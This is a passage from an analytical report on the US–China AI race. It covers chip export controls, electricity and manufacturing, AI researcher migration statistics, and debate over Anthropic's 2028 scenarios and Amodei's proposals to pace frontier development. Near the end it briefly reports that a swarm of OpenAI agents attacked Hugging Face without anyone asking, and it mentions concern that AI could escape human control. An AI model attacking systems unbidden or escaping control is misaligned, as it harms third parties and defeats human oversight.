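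The rule also covers customers who train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

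A Chinese company could do useful work below the threshold, but it would struggle to keep up with the frontier. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to perform the training compute that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. Matching Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, would take about seven years. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of centres, so a company might still rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected operators.

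Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear.

#### H200 sales

The United States had earlier loosened its controls on chip sales to China. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best, out of China. Six days later, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case. Chinese officials initially held back purchases because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so a US licence doesn't show that any chips have arrived.

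#### Do the controls make China self-sufficient?

Ding warns that export controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and push supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders fund Huawei's work on better chips. Bloomberg Intelligence credits part of China's progress to researchers who adapt their models to domestic hardware.

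Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that Chinese factories have still made little progress in the hardest parts of the supply chain. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's, which is evidence that the controls have not helped China catch up so far. But the forecast covers only two years, while the dispute is about the next ten or twenty, and nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Both sides could be right, since controls might slow China for several years and leave it less dependent afterwards. Controls make more sense for people who expect transformative AI soon than for people who, like Ding, think its main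 effects on national power may take a decade or more.

### Money

80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies charge less, so their revenue understates how much people use their models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

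Low prices help Chinese models spread but leave less money for chips. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. American cloud companies have much more to spend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest of them has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023.

But Chinese labs can raise money. CAISI reports that investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. The July valuation is about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. It reflects investors' hopes, but Z.ai can sell shares at that price and use the money to buy chips, if it can find them.

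### Electricity and factories

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. Chhabra told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Much of this was solar and wind power, which doesn't run all the time, but China also has 80–100% more capacity than it needs at peak demand, compared with about 15% in a typical American regional grid.

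More electricity can partly make up for worse chips, because a data centre can link many weak chips to do the work of fewer strong ones if it has the extra power to run them. This still requires enough weak chips, and China can currently power more AI chips than it can obtain. Some American developers, by contrast, struggle to find power for the chips they can buy.

By Chhabra's account, China also has a manufacturing and defence industry more than twice the size of America's and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, but the scale of installation suggests that Chinese factories could adopt AI-controlled machines quickly, because they have the suppliers and technicians. Quick adoption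 would matter greatly if growth came to depend on robots building more robots, as in Davidson's argument.

### Who is using AI more

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at developing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy. His main example is cloud computing. China has large cloud companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Companies that already rent computing over the internet can add AI more easily, so this gap could slow adoption in China.

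Cloud use is only an indirect measure of AI use, and a Chinese company can run an open-weight model on its own servers. Some direct evidence suggests that AI is widely used in China. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, which is more than a quarter of China's population if nearly all of them live there. ChatGPT has over twice as many users each week, but they are spread across the world. Even so, chatbot use doesn't show that AI has made Chinese companies more productive.

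People also disagree about how quickly AI will change armed forces. Anthropic says the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a new capability could reach the field in weeks. Ding thinks AI is more likely to follow the path of electricity, which took decades to change armies and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in how efficiently its military and civilian industries share technology, facilities and staff. If he is right, China's power to give orders to its companies has so far brought less military advantage than one might expect from its policy of military-civil fusion.

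### Foreign use of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad because they are free. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use one of these models, Kimi K2.5. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. Anthropic says that businesses still use them less than closed models, and that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private.

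In its 2025 tests, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. This could affect what people read about Taiwan or Xinjiang, but it makes little difference to a company that uses the model to write software. Users can also change the political content of an open-weight model's answers. Perplexity offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

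Downloaded Chinese models give Beijing less influence than a service it could cut off. China would gain more leverage if foreign governments came to depend on Chinese data centres, chips or regular updates.

### The Gulf monarchies and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both closed autocracies, are trying to become AI powers with American help. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI plans to use part of it. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large.

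In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. The campus would need many more licences to reach its full size, so the United States can keep bargaining over the terms.

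As these Gulf data centres fill up, a count of chips by location would show power moving toward autocracies, but it is harder to determine who controls the chips. The host government controls the land and electricity and could seize the buildings. American companies run many of the systems, and the US government could stop deliveries of replacement chips. The Gulf governments would gain most from chips that their own companies own and operate. The November 2026 rule also covers Gulf data centres, so a centre that rented large amounts of compute to Chinese companies would need a licence.

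Russia plays little part in this competition. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, and does not mention Russia even among the middle powers. Russia faces the same restrictions on renting chips as China. But it can download Chinese models, so it may be able to use AI for repression and war without developing frontier models.

### Which way the measures point

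| Measure | Who is ahead | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States, by about half a year | Unclear |
| AI chips | United States and its allies, by a wide margin | Probably further toward them, at least to 2027 |
| AI revenue | United States, by about ten to one | Unclear |
| Electricity | China | Toward China |
| Factories and robots | China | Probably toward China |
| Business use | United States, if cloud use is a good guide | Unclear |
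| Foreign use of open-weight models | China | Toward China until at least 2025 |
| Data centres in the Gulf | United States controls the chip supply | More chips in autocracies, under American conditions |

These figures give little support to the idea that AI itself is already moving power toward autocracies. China's strongest advantages, in electricity and manufacturing, came from decades of investment that had little to do with AI. These advantages would become more valuable if China obtained enough chips, or if AI's largest effects came through robots. The democracies' advantage depends heavily on chips, and a change in American export policy or a war over Taiwan could alter the balance in chips within a few years.

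## Migration data: where AI researchers go and how much it matters

More of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. As recently as 2022, more worked in the United States. China may be training more researchers, keeping more of those it trains, or attracting researchers from democracies. Any of these would raise China's share, but only the last would take away researchers whom democracies already have.

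### How the trackers work

The longest data series on the migration of AI researchers covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the series with the 2019 conference. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, its staff drew a random sample of papers, looked up the authors on LinkedIn and personal websites, and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for the country of origin. The 2022 sample had 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

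The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series in September 2026, tracing 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference with help from AI tools. The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the rest come from the newer study.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
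|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Each figure could be off by several points. MacroPolo originally put the American share in 2022 at 42%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist traced the researchers behind 600 papers from 2025 and found 37% of them in China. But all these counts show China's share rising.

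The table shows where researchers are, not how many moved in a given year. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2025 the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are the number of authors working in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so some of the moves may have happened 20 years ago. Carnegie also finds that 30 Chinese-trained authors work in the United States for every American-trained author in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio may also include people who moved long ago.

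Conference authors are also an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that the Carnegie sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, and leaves out authors without an online profile. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* reports that only 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from China, although the contributor list includes marketing and design staff.

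Broader counts differ even on which country has more researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also counts developers, puts the United States first. The data company Digital Science counts active researchers and finds more in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, but 47% of the researchers in China are students.

### Why China's share rose

Training and retention contributed about equally to the rise in China's share of authors since 2022. If China had kept only 57% of the authors it trained, as it did in 2022, about 34% of all authors would have worked there in 2025 instead of 41%. If it had kept 69%, its 2025 rate, but trained only its 2022 share of authors, the figure would have been about 33%. Recruiting foreigners contributed almost nothing, since 97% of the authors working in China had taken their first degree there.

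The United States' share of authors fell between 2022 and 2025, but if the samples are representative of the whole conference, the number working there roughly doubled, from 4,400 to 8,700. The number of Chinese-trained authors working outside China also more than doubled, from about 1,900 to 4,600, while the number working in China quadrupled, from about 2,500 to 10,200. The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so its authors may be a less select group.

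### How many come back

The Economist found that the share of Chinese researchers with a foreign graduate degree who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The returnees", 2026). But about three-fifths of Chinese-trained researchers now stay in China for graduate school. If all the others went abroad and 28% of them returned, returnees would make up only about one in six of the Chinese-trained researchers working in China.

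Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals, which is a better way to measure departures. Of the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in the 2019 sample who were working at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to China and 3 had gone elsewhere. The sample is small, so the true share who went to China could be between about 5% and 18%. The study also can't show whether researchers who arrived after 2019 are as likely to stay.

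Departures may have risen recently. Recruitment firms counted more than 30 senior US-based researchers who moved to China over 12 months, up from single digits the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). About 3,000 Chinese-trained authors at the 2025 conference worked in the United States, so 30 departures would be about 1% of that group. Recruiters hear about only some moves, and they have an interest in making the market look busy.

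A few returnees can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Wu Yonghui, who helped develop Google's Gemini, now leads AI research at ByteDance.

DeepSeek depends less on returnees. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Eighty had some American affiliation, and this group was the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations each. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the first version of the study, found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

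Zegart and Johnston also report that 70% of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and they conclude that the United States has a retention problem. Their sample can't support that conclusion because it consists of people who wrote papers with a Chinese company, which leaves out nearly everyone who moved to the United States and stayed. The sample is much better evidence that China can now train a frontier AI team at home.

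These figures show that China has largely stopped losing the researchers it trains, but not that researchers from democracies are moving there in significant numbers. Other autocracies differ widely. India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, kept only 10% of the 411 authors in the 2025 sample who took their first degrees there. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, after the invasion of Ukraine. Singapore, which V-Dem also classifies as an electoral autocracy, attracts foreigners, and two of its universities are now among the top 20 institutions in the Carnegie ranking. But Singapore is a close American partner, and its gains do little for China.

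### Fewer arrivals in the United States

The United States may be losing more from people who never come than from people who leave. The *AI Index* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This means that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year and 55 in the year before. Fortune (2026) adds that more still enter the country than leave.

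A fall of 80% in one year is suspiciously large, and delays in recording recent moves could explain part of it. The Institute of International Education surveyed American colleges and found that new foreign enrolments in all subjects fell by only 17% in autumn 2025. But other evidence also suggests a decline. InfoCom reports that the share of engineers at Beijing's Tsinghua University who apply to American institutions fell from 50% before 2020 to 20% in 2026.

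When fewer researchers move to a country, the number working there falls slowly, because most of those already there stay. But the field is growing so fast that a country's share can fall even if its number of researchers doesn't. If the number of authors in the United States had stayed the same between 2022 and 2025, the country's share would have dropped from 46% to about 17%.

The United States depends heavily on immigrants for AI talent. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that noncitizens earned nearly half of the country's AI-relevant doctorates. China already produces more of these doctorates than the United States, and its numbers are growing faster.

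### What policy has changed

American policy has given Chinese researchers several reasons to leave or stay away. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department investigated scientists for undisclosed links to China under its China Initiative. A 2020 order kept out some Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions involved in military-civil fusion. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Officials later exempted many people already in the country, including students who switch to an H-1B. His administration also cancelled research grants and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut for 2026.

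The fee and the research cuts can't explain most of the change in the NeurIPS data. The share of Chinese-trained authors working in China rose by 20 points between 2019 and 2022, before either measure, and by 12 points afterwards. The earlier period included pandemic travel restrictions, and researchers became less mobile worldwide. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of researchers working outside their home country dropped from 55% to 42%. The share of Indian researchers working in India also rose from almost none to a fifth in those years, although the US government had no campaign against Indian scientists.

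There is more direct evidence about the China Initiative. ICAS, a research institute in Washington, cites a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. It also reports that about 900 scientists left the country in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that the share of them who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. But departures were already rising before the initiative began in 2018, and these figures cover all sciences, not just AI. The Carnegie study identifies visa restrictions and better jobs in China only as likely reasons for staying there.

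Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute that American restrictions weaken the United States' own talent base more than they harm China. China's high retention fits this view, because a Chinese student who cannot enter the United States can now find good training and work at home. The restrictions might still protect military secrets, an effect that migration trackers don't measure.

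#### What China offers

Chinese companies now compete on pay. In Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, a Beijing headhunter describes flying to California after Meta announced layoffs. Some clients had agreed to match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. According to The Business Times, a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that leading Chinese companies offered technical managers 2–3 million yuan a year (about $300,000–$400,000). Universities offered associate professorships with the right to build a team. Zhu Song-Chun, who returned in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, reportedly told a friend that China gave him resources he could never have got in America.

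The best test of a Chinese recruitment scheme covers all the sciences. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023, *Science*) studied the Young Thousand Talents programme, which offered money and posts to early-career researchers abroad. The programme attracted good scientists but generally not the very best. Those who returned published more as leaders of research teams than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams. So the money appears to have made returnees more productive, but the study doesn't show how many would have come back without it.

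China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates enter without a job offer. A year later, The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) found that recruitment was struggling despite large research grants. Only about 100 of the roughly 4,200 authors working in China in the Carnegie sample had a first degree from another country, and some of those may be Chinese citizens who studied abroad. The K visa was too new to have had much effect on that count.

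The Gulf monarchies have more experience hiring foreigners. Abu Dhabi opened an AI university in 2019 and recruited Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to lead it. The UAE also offers ten-year residence permits to skilled specialists. The headline results of the NeurIPS trackers don't cover the Gulf, so they can't show whether these offers have drawn many researchers there. The university has also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which lets it employ people who don't want to move.

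#### Limits on leaving

China also restricts departures. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta then sought to buy it. The Business Times reports that Chinese authorities investigated the deal and barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. Regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff abroad. MiroMind, another company that had moved staff overseas, later received a warning. The Wall Street Journal reports that since early 2025 Chinese officials have advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States.

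Beijing has also adopted rules that let it bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Migration data doesn't distinguish researchers who want to stay from those who aren't allowed to leave. But most of the rise in retention came before these cases, so the restrictions did not cause it. They could even reduce the number of researchers who return, since some might worry about being unable to leave again.

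### The scientists Germany expelled

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law dismissing Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, including professors. German universities lost around 15% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians, with losses ranging from nobody in some departments to more than half the staff in others. Economists can treat the expulsions as a natural experiment because the government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics rather than their departments' performance.

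Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the later Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. His earlier study, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), found that scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive when their colleagues left, so the harm came from losing those colleagues and failing to replace them with others as good.

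In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new inventors entered those fields, not because existing ones produced more. If AI researchers have a similar effect, part of the value of someone like Yang Zhilin to China is the people he trains and attracts.

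In this case talent fled an autocracy, and a democracy benefited. It is a poor model for China today, which is trying to attract researchers rather than expelling them because of their ancestry. A closer parallel is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States lost to China. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but American officials accused him of being a communist in 1950 and let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme. Chinese scientists still cite his story as a reason to return.

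### Researchers and chips

Equipment may matter more in AI research, relative to people, than Waldinger's results suggest. German universities could rebuild after the war, but a country under export controls can't easily replace the chips it lacks. A chemist in the 1930s also needed far less equipment than an AI researcher does today.

A simple formula shows how the two might trade off:

research output = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

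*L* is the number of researchers, *C* is compute, and *a* is the weight on researchers. Suppose China has 1.2 times as many leading researchers as the United States (41% against 34%) and a sixteenth of the compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates.

| Weight on researchers (*a*) | Chinese research output, as a share of American |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
| 0.94 | about equal |

By this formula, China's lead in researchers would make up for its shortage of chips only if compute hardly mattered. The formula treats all researchers as equally good and assumes that more people can always compensate to some extent for fewer chips. But if most ideas need large experiments, extra researchers will just wait for their turn on the machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic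 and DeepSeek. In one version of their model the two substitute easily, and in another they hardly do at all.

Mint reports that Mark Zuckerberg was offering pay packages of $100 million in 2025, enough to buy nearly 3,000 advanced chips at $35,000 each. Meta evidently thought a few individuals were worth that much, though part of the pay may be for keeping them away from rivals, and such offers go only to people with rare experience. Frontier teams are also small. Seven DeepSeek papers have 356 authors in total, 31 of whom worked on all seven. China already has thousands of researchers good enough to publish at NeurIPS, so another thousand might help it less than a few dozen who know how an American laboratory trains its best models.

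### If AI does the research

If AI could automate research, a country's compute could matter more than its number of human researchers. Suppose one country has 12,000 human researchers and another has 10,000, but the second has 16 times the compute. If the first could run AI systems equal to 10,000 researchers, the second could run the equivalent of 160,000. Counting humans and AI together, the first would have the equivalent of 22,000 researchers and the second 170,000, so the first country's lead of 2,000 human researchers would hardly matter.

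Before that point, migration could matter more than it does now. If AI makes each researcher several times as productive, a country loses several times as much when one leaves. People who know how to direct these systems well would be especially valuable, and they could also take unpublished methods with them.

Doctoral students take longer to contribute. Someone who started a doctorate in Beijing instead of Boston in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2031. If AI has taken over most AI research by then, that choice will have little effect on which country leads. If AI instead takes decades to spread through the economy, as Ding expects, China's ability to train large numbers of engineers at home could matter more than a few dozen returnees.

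## Scenarios, surveys and probability estimates

How much it matters where doctoral students go depends on how soon AI can do research, and no data can settle that in advance. People therefore write scenarios to reason about such a future. A scenario can show whether each event could cause the next and whether governments and companies would have a reason to act as described, but it can't show how likely the whole chain of events is. Vivid detail can mislead readers, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable.

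### Anthropic's two scenarios

The best-known scenarios about AI and autocracy are in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and Chinese AI companies sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, the United States has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI faster than the United States does, and its cheap data centres spread, especially in poorer countries.

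The second scenario looks a lot like the present, since Chinese models are only about half a year behind. The main difference is that the scenario's 2028 models are far more powerful. The argument therefore depends on when such models arrive and what a government could do with them.

#### The date

Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. In an earlier statement on the Paris AI summit, it said the technology might come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Jeffrey Ding, replying in ChinAI to the paper with the 2028 forecast, notes that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also gave 2026 or 2027 in January 2025, and jokes that this technology is always two years away. The expected date moved one or two years later in the 16 months between the two forecasts, so the wait hardly got shorter.

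That is a good reason to distrust the exact year, but a weaker reason to expect a wait of decades. The new date is still within Anthropic's earlier limit of 2030. A reader who admires Ding's book commented on his reply, objecting that he gives only a sentence to the possibility of AI speeding up its own development.

Amodei is more cautious than his company's paper. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away or considerably further off. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He adds that nothing in the essay is meant to express certainty "or even likelihood".

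He calls such a system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The country's population is 10 million in an interview with ChinaTalk, 50 million in the January essay and 100 million in an essay from June. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

#### Enforcers, armies and norms

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to carry out repression, and that AI may remove this limit. In Xinjiang, its example of AI-enabled repression, police officers still made the arrests. Amodei thinks a powerful enough AI could read most of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. Such a list would produce the kind of false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, because a system that guesses at unspoken opinions has less evidence than one that looks for people organising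 protests.

Ding checked the source for Anthropic's claim that a new military capability could reach the field in weeks. The source discusses the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there. He also describes three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code the AI had written. If a team of three had to reorganise its work around AI, an army will need much longer to do the same.

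The claim about speed is more convincing for cyberwarfare, which needs no factories. Firefox's developers, with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. Ding grants that this warning has some validity, because Chinese rules might require a lab to report software flaws to the state, though it is unclear whom they cover. He isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

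The least supported premise is that the political system that builds the best AI will set the world's norms for using it. Anthropic mostly asserts this, but a leading country will spread its norms only if it has some and wants to. The United States leads now, and its government hasn't used that lead to promote the rules Anthropic wants. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development and has said "whoever wins AI wins".

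Ding calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. Like CSIS, he recalls the old hope that the internet would make countries democratic. He also quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese-style internet infrastructure shouldn't increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism. This fits the trade studies, which found better evidence that Chinese technology strengthens existing autocracies than that it creates new ones.

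The second scenario gives a coherent account of how China might become stronger, but it doesn't explain how autocracy would spread or become permanent. In its detailed version, Chinese hackers get into American infrastructure and Beijing gains influence over countries that use its data centres. No country becomes an autocracy, and no dictator who would otherwise have fallen stays in power.

### How a lead would become domination

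Anthropic's remedy is for democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it argues would give them time to write the rules and make Beijing more willing to cooperate. It also thinks a lead in compute would compound, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. But Anthropic accepts that a lead in models isn't enough, because China could come out ahead by adopting slightly worse models much faster. On this point the company is closer to Ding than the tone of their dispute suggests, though Ding thinks China is the slower adopter.

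In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He gives no comparison for a gap of one year, or of six months, which is roughly how far behind China is.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has skipped most of the argument. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, and neither release would change what one country can do to the other. According to Bauschard, a lead matters when it produces a specific gap in capability, such as China being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure with software that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. The gap would have to work outside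 a benchmark, survive the other side's countermeasures and last beyond the next model release. Drones would also require minerals, factories, trained units and transport.

In his January essay, Amodei says countermeasures will work only for a country whose AI is comparably powerful. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. That would require a very strong feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the current loop is too weak for progress to sustain itself.

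Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country that had fallen behind. AI might find its submarines, blind the satellites that warn it of an attack, or influence the people who operate its weapons. He admits these things may not be feasible but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. The high stakes may be a good reason to prepare, but they don't make the outcome more likely.

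Amodei would not be satisfied with an even balance of power between blocs. If several blocs had powerful AI, each government might use it against its own people, who would have none. This could happen without any shift in world power. An American lead would prevent it only if the United States and its allies used their strength to limit repression inside other countries, which Amodei suggests they might do.

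Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay he is answering, Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI will do what governments tell it. Amodei could reply that these are separate dangers and that either might happen. But the more likely he thinks loss of control is, the less likely he should think an AI-powered dictatorship is, since a dictator needs AI that obeys him.

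### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
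2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Bauschard reports the argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and could then dominate them militarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wants to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China and better protect American models against theft and copying.

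If Chinese labs keep their current pace, American labs can delay their models only by the length of their lead before China catches up. With a lead of 6.5 months, for example, American labs working at half speed would be level with China after 13 months, and their models would be 6.5 months later than they would otherwise have been. A different speed would change how long the lead lasts, but not the total delay. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. On current measurements, a delay that long would let China pass unless the American lead grows first or China slows down too.

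If the United States slowed its AI development, China might slow down too without meaning to. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close largely by copying American models, and if so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Ding doubts that they depend on copying. The United States therefore has more room to slow down if Anthropic is right than if Ding is.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China that Amodei envisages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The column objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside Chinese labs could tell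 the difference, but Beijing would have to let them in.

The same column describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The outcome depends on four things: the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how harmful it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the players are that there is a prize to win. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, which Amodei's essay assumes according to the column, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. The column says that in the model the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. If so, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might achieve more than Amodei allows. But a two-player model leaves out the race among American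 companies, which is the race he most directly wants to slow.

### Anthropic's stake in the argument

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, whose models are cheaper, and is preparing to list its shares. The New Indian Express says people expect the listing to exceed two trillion dollars. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense.

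Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf doubts that the embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators well, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. Banks also have inspectors working inside them, Karpf notes, but only because governments require it and can impose large fines.

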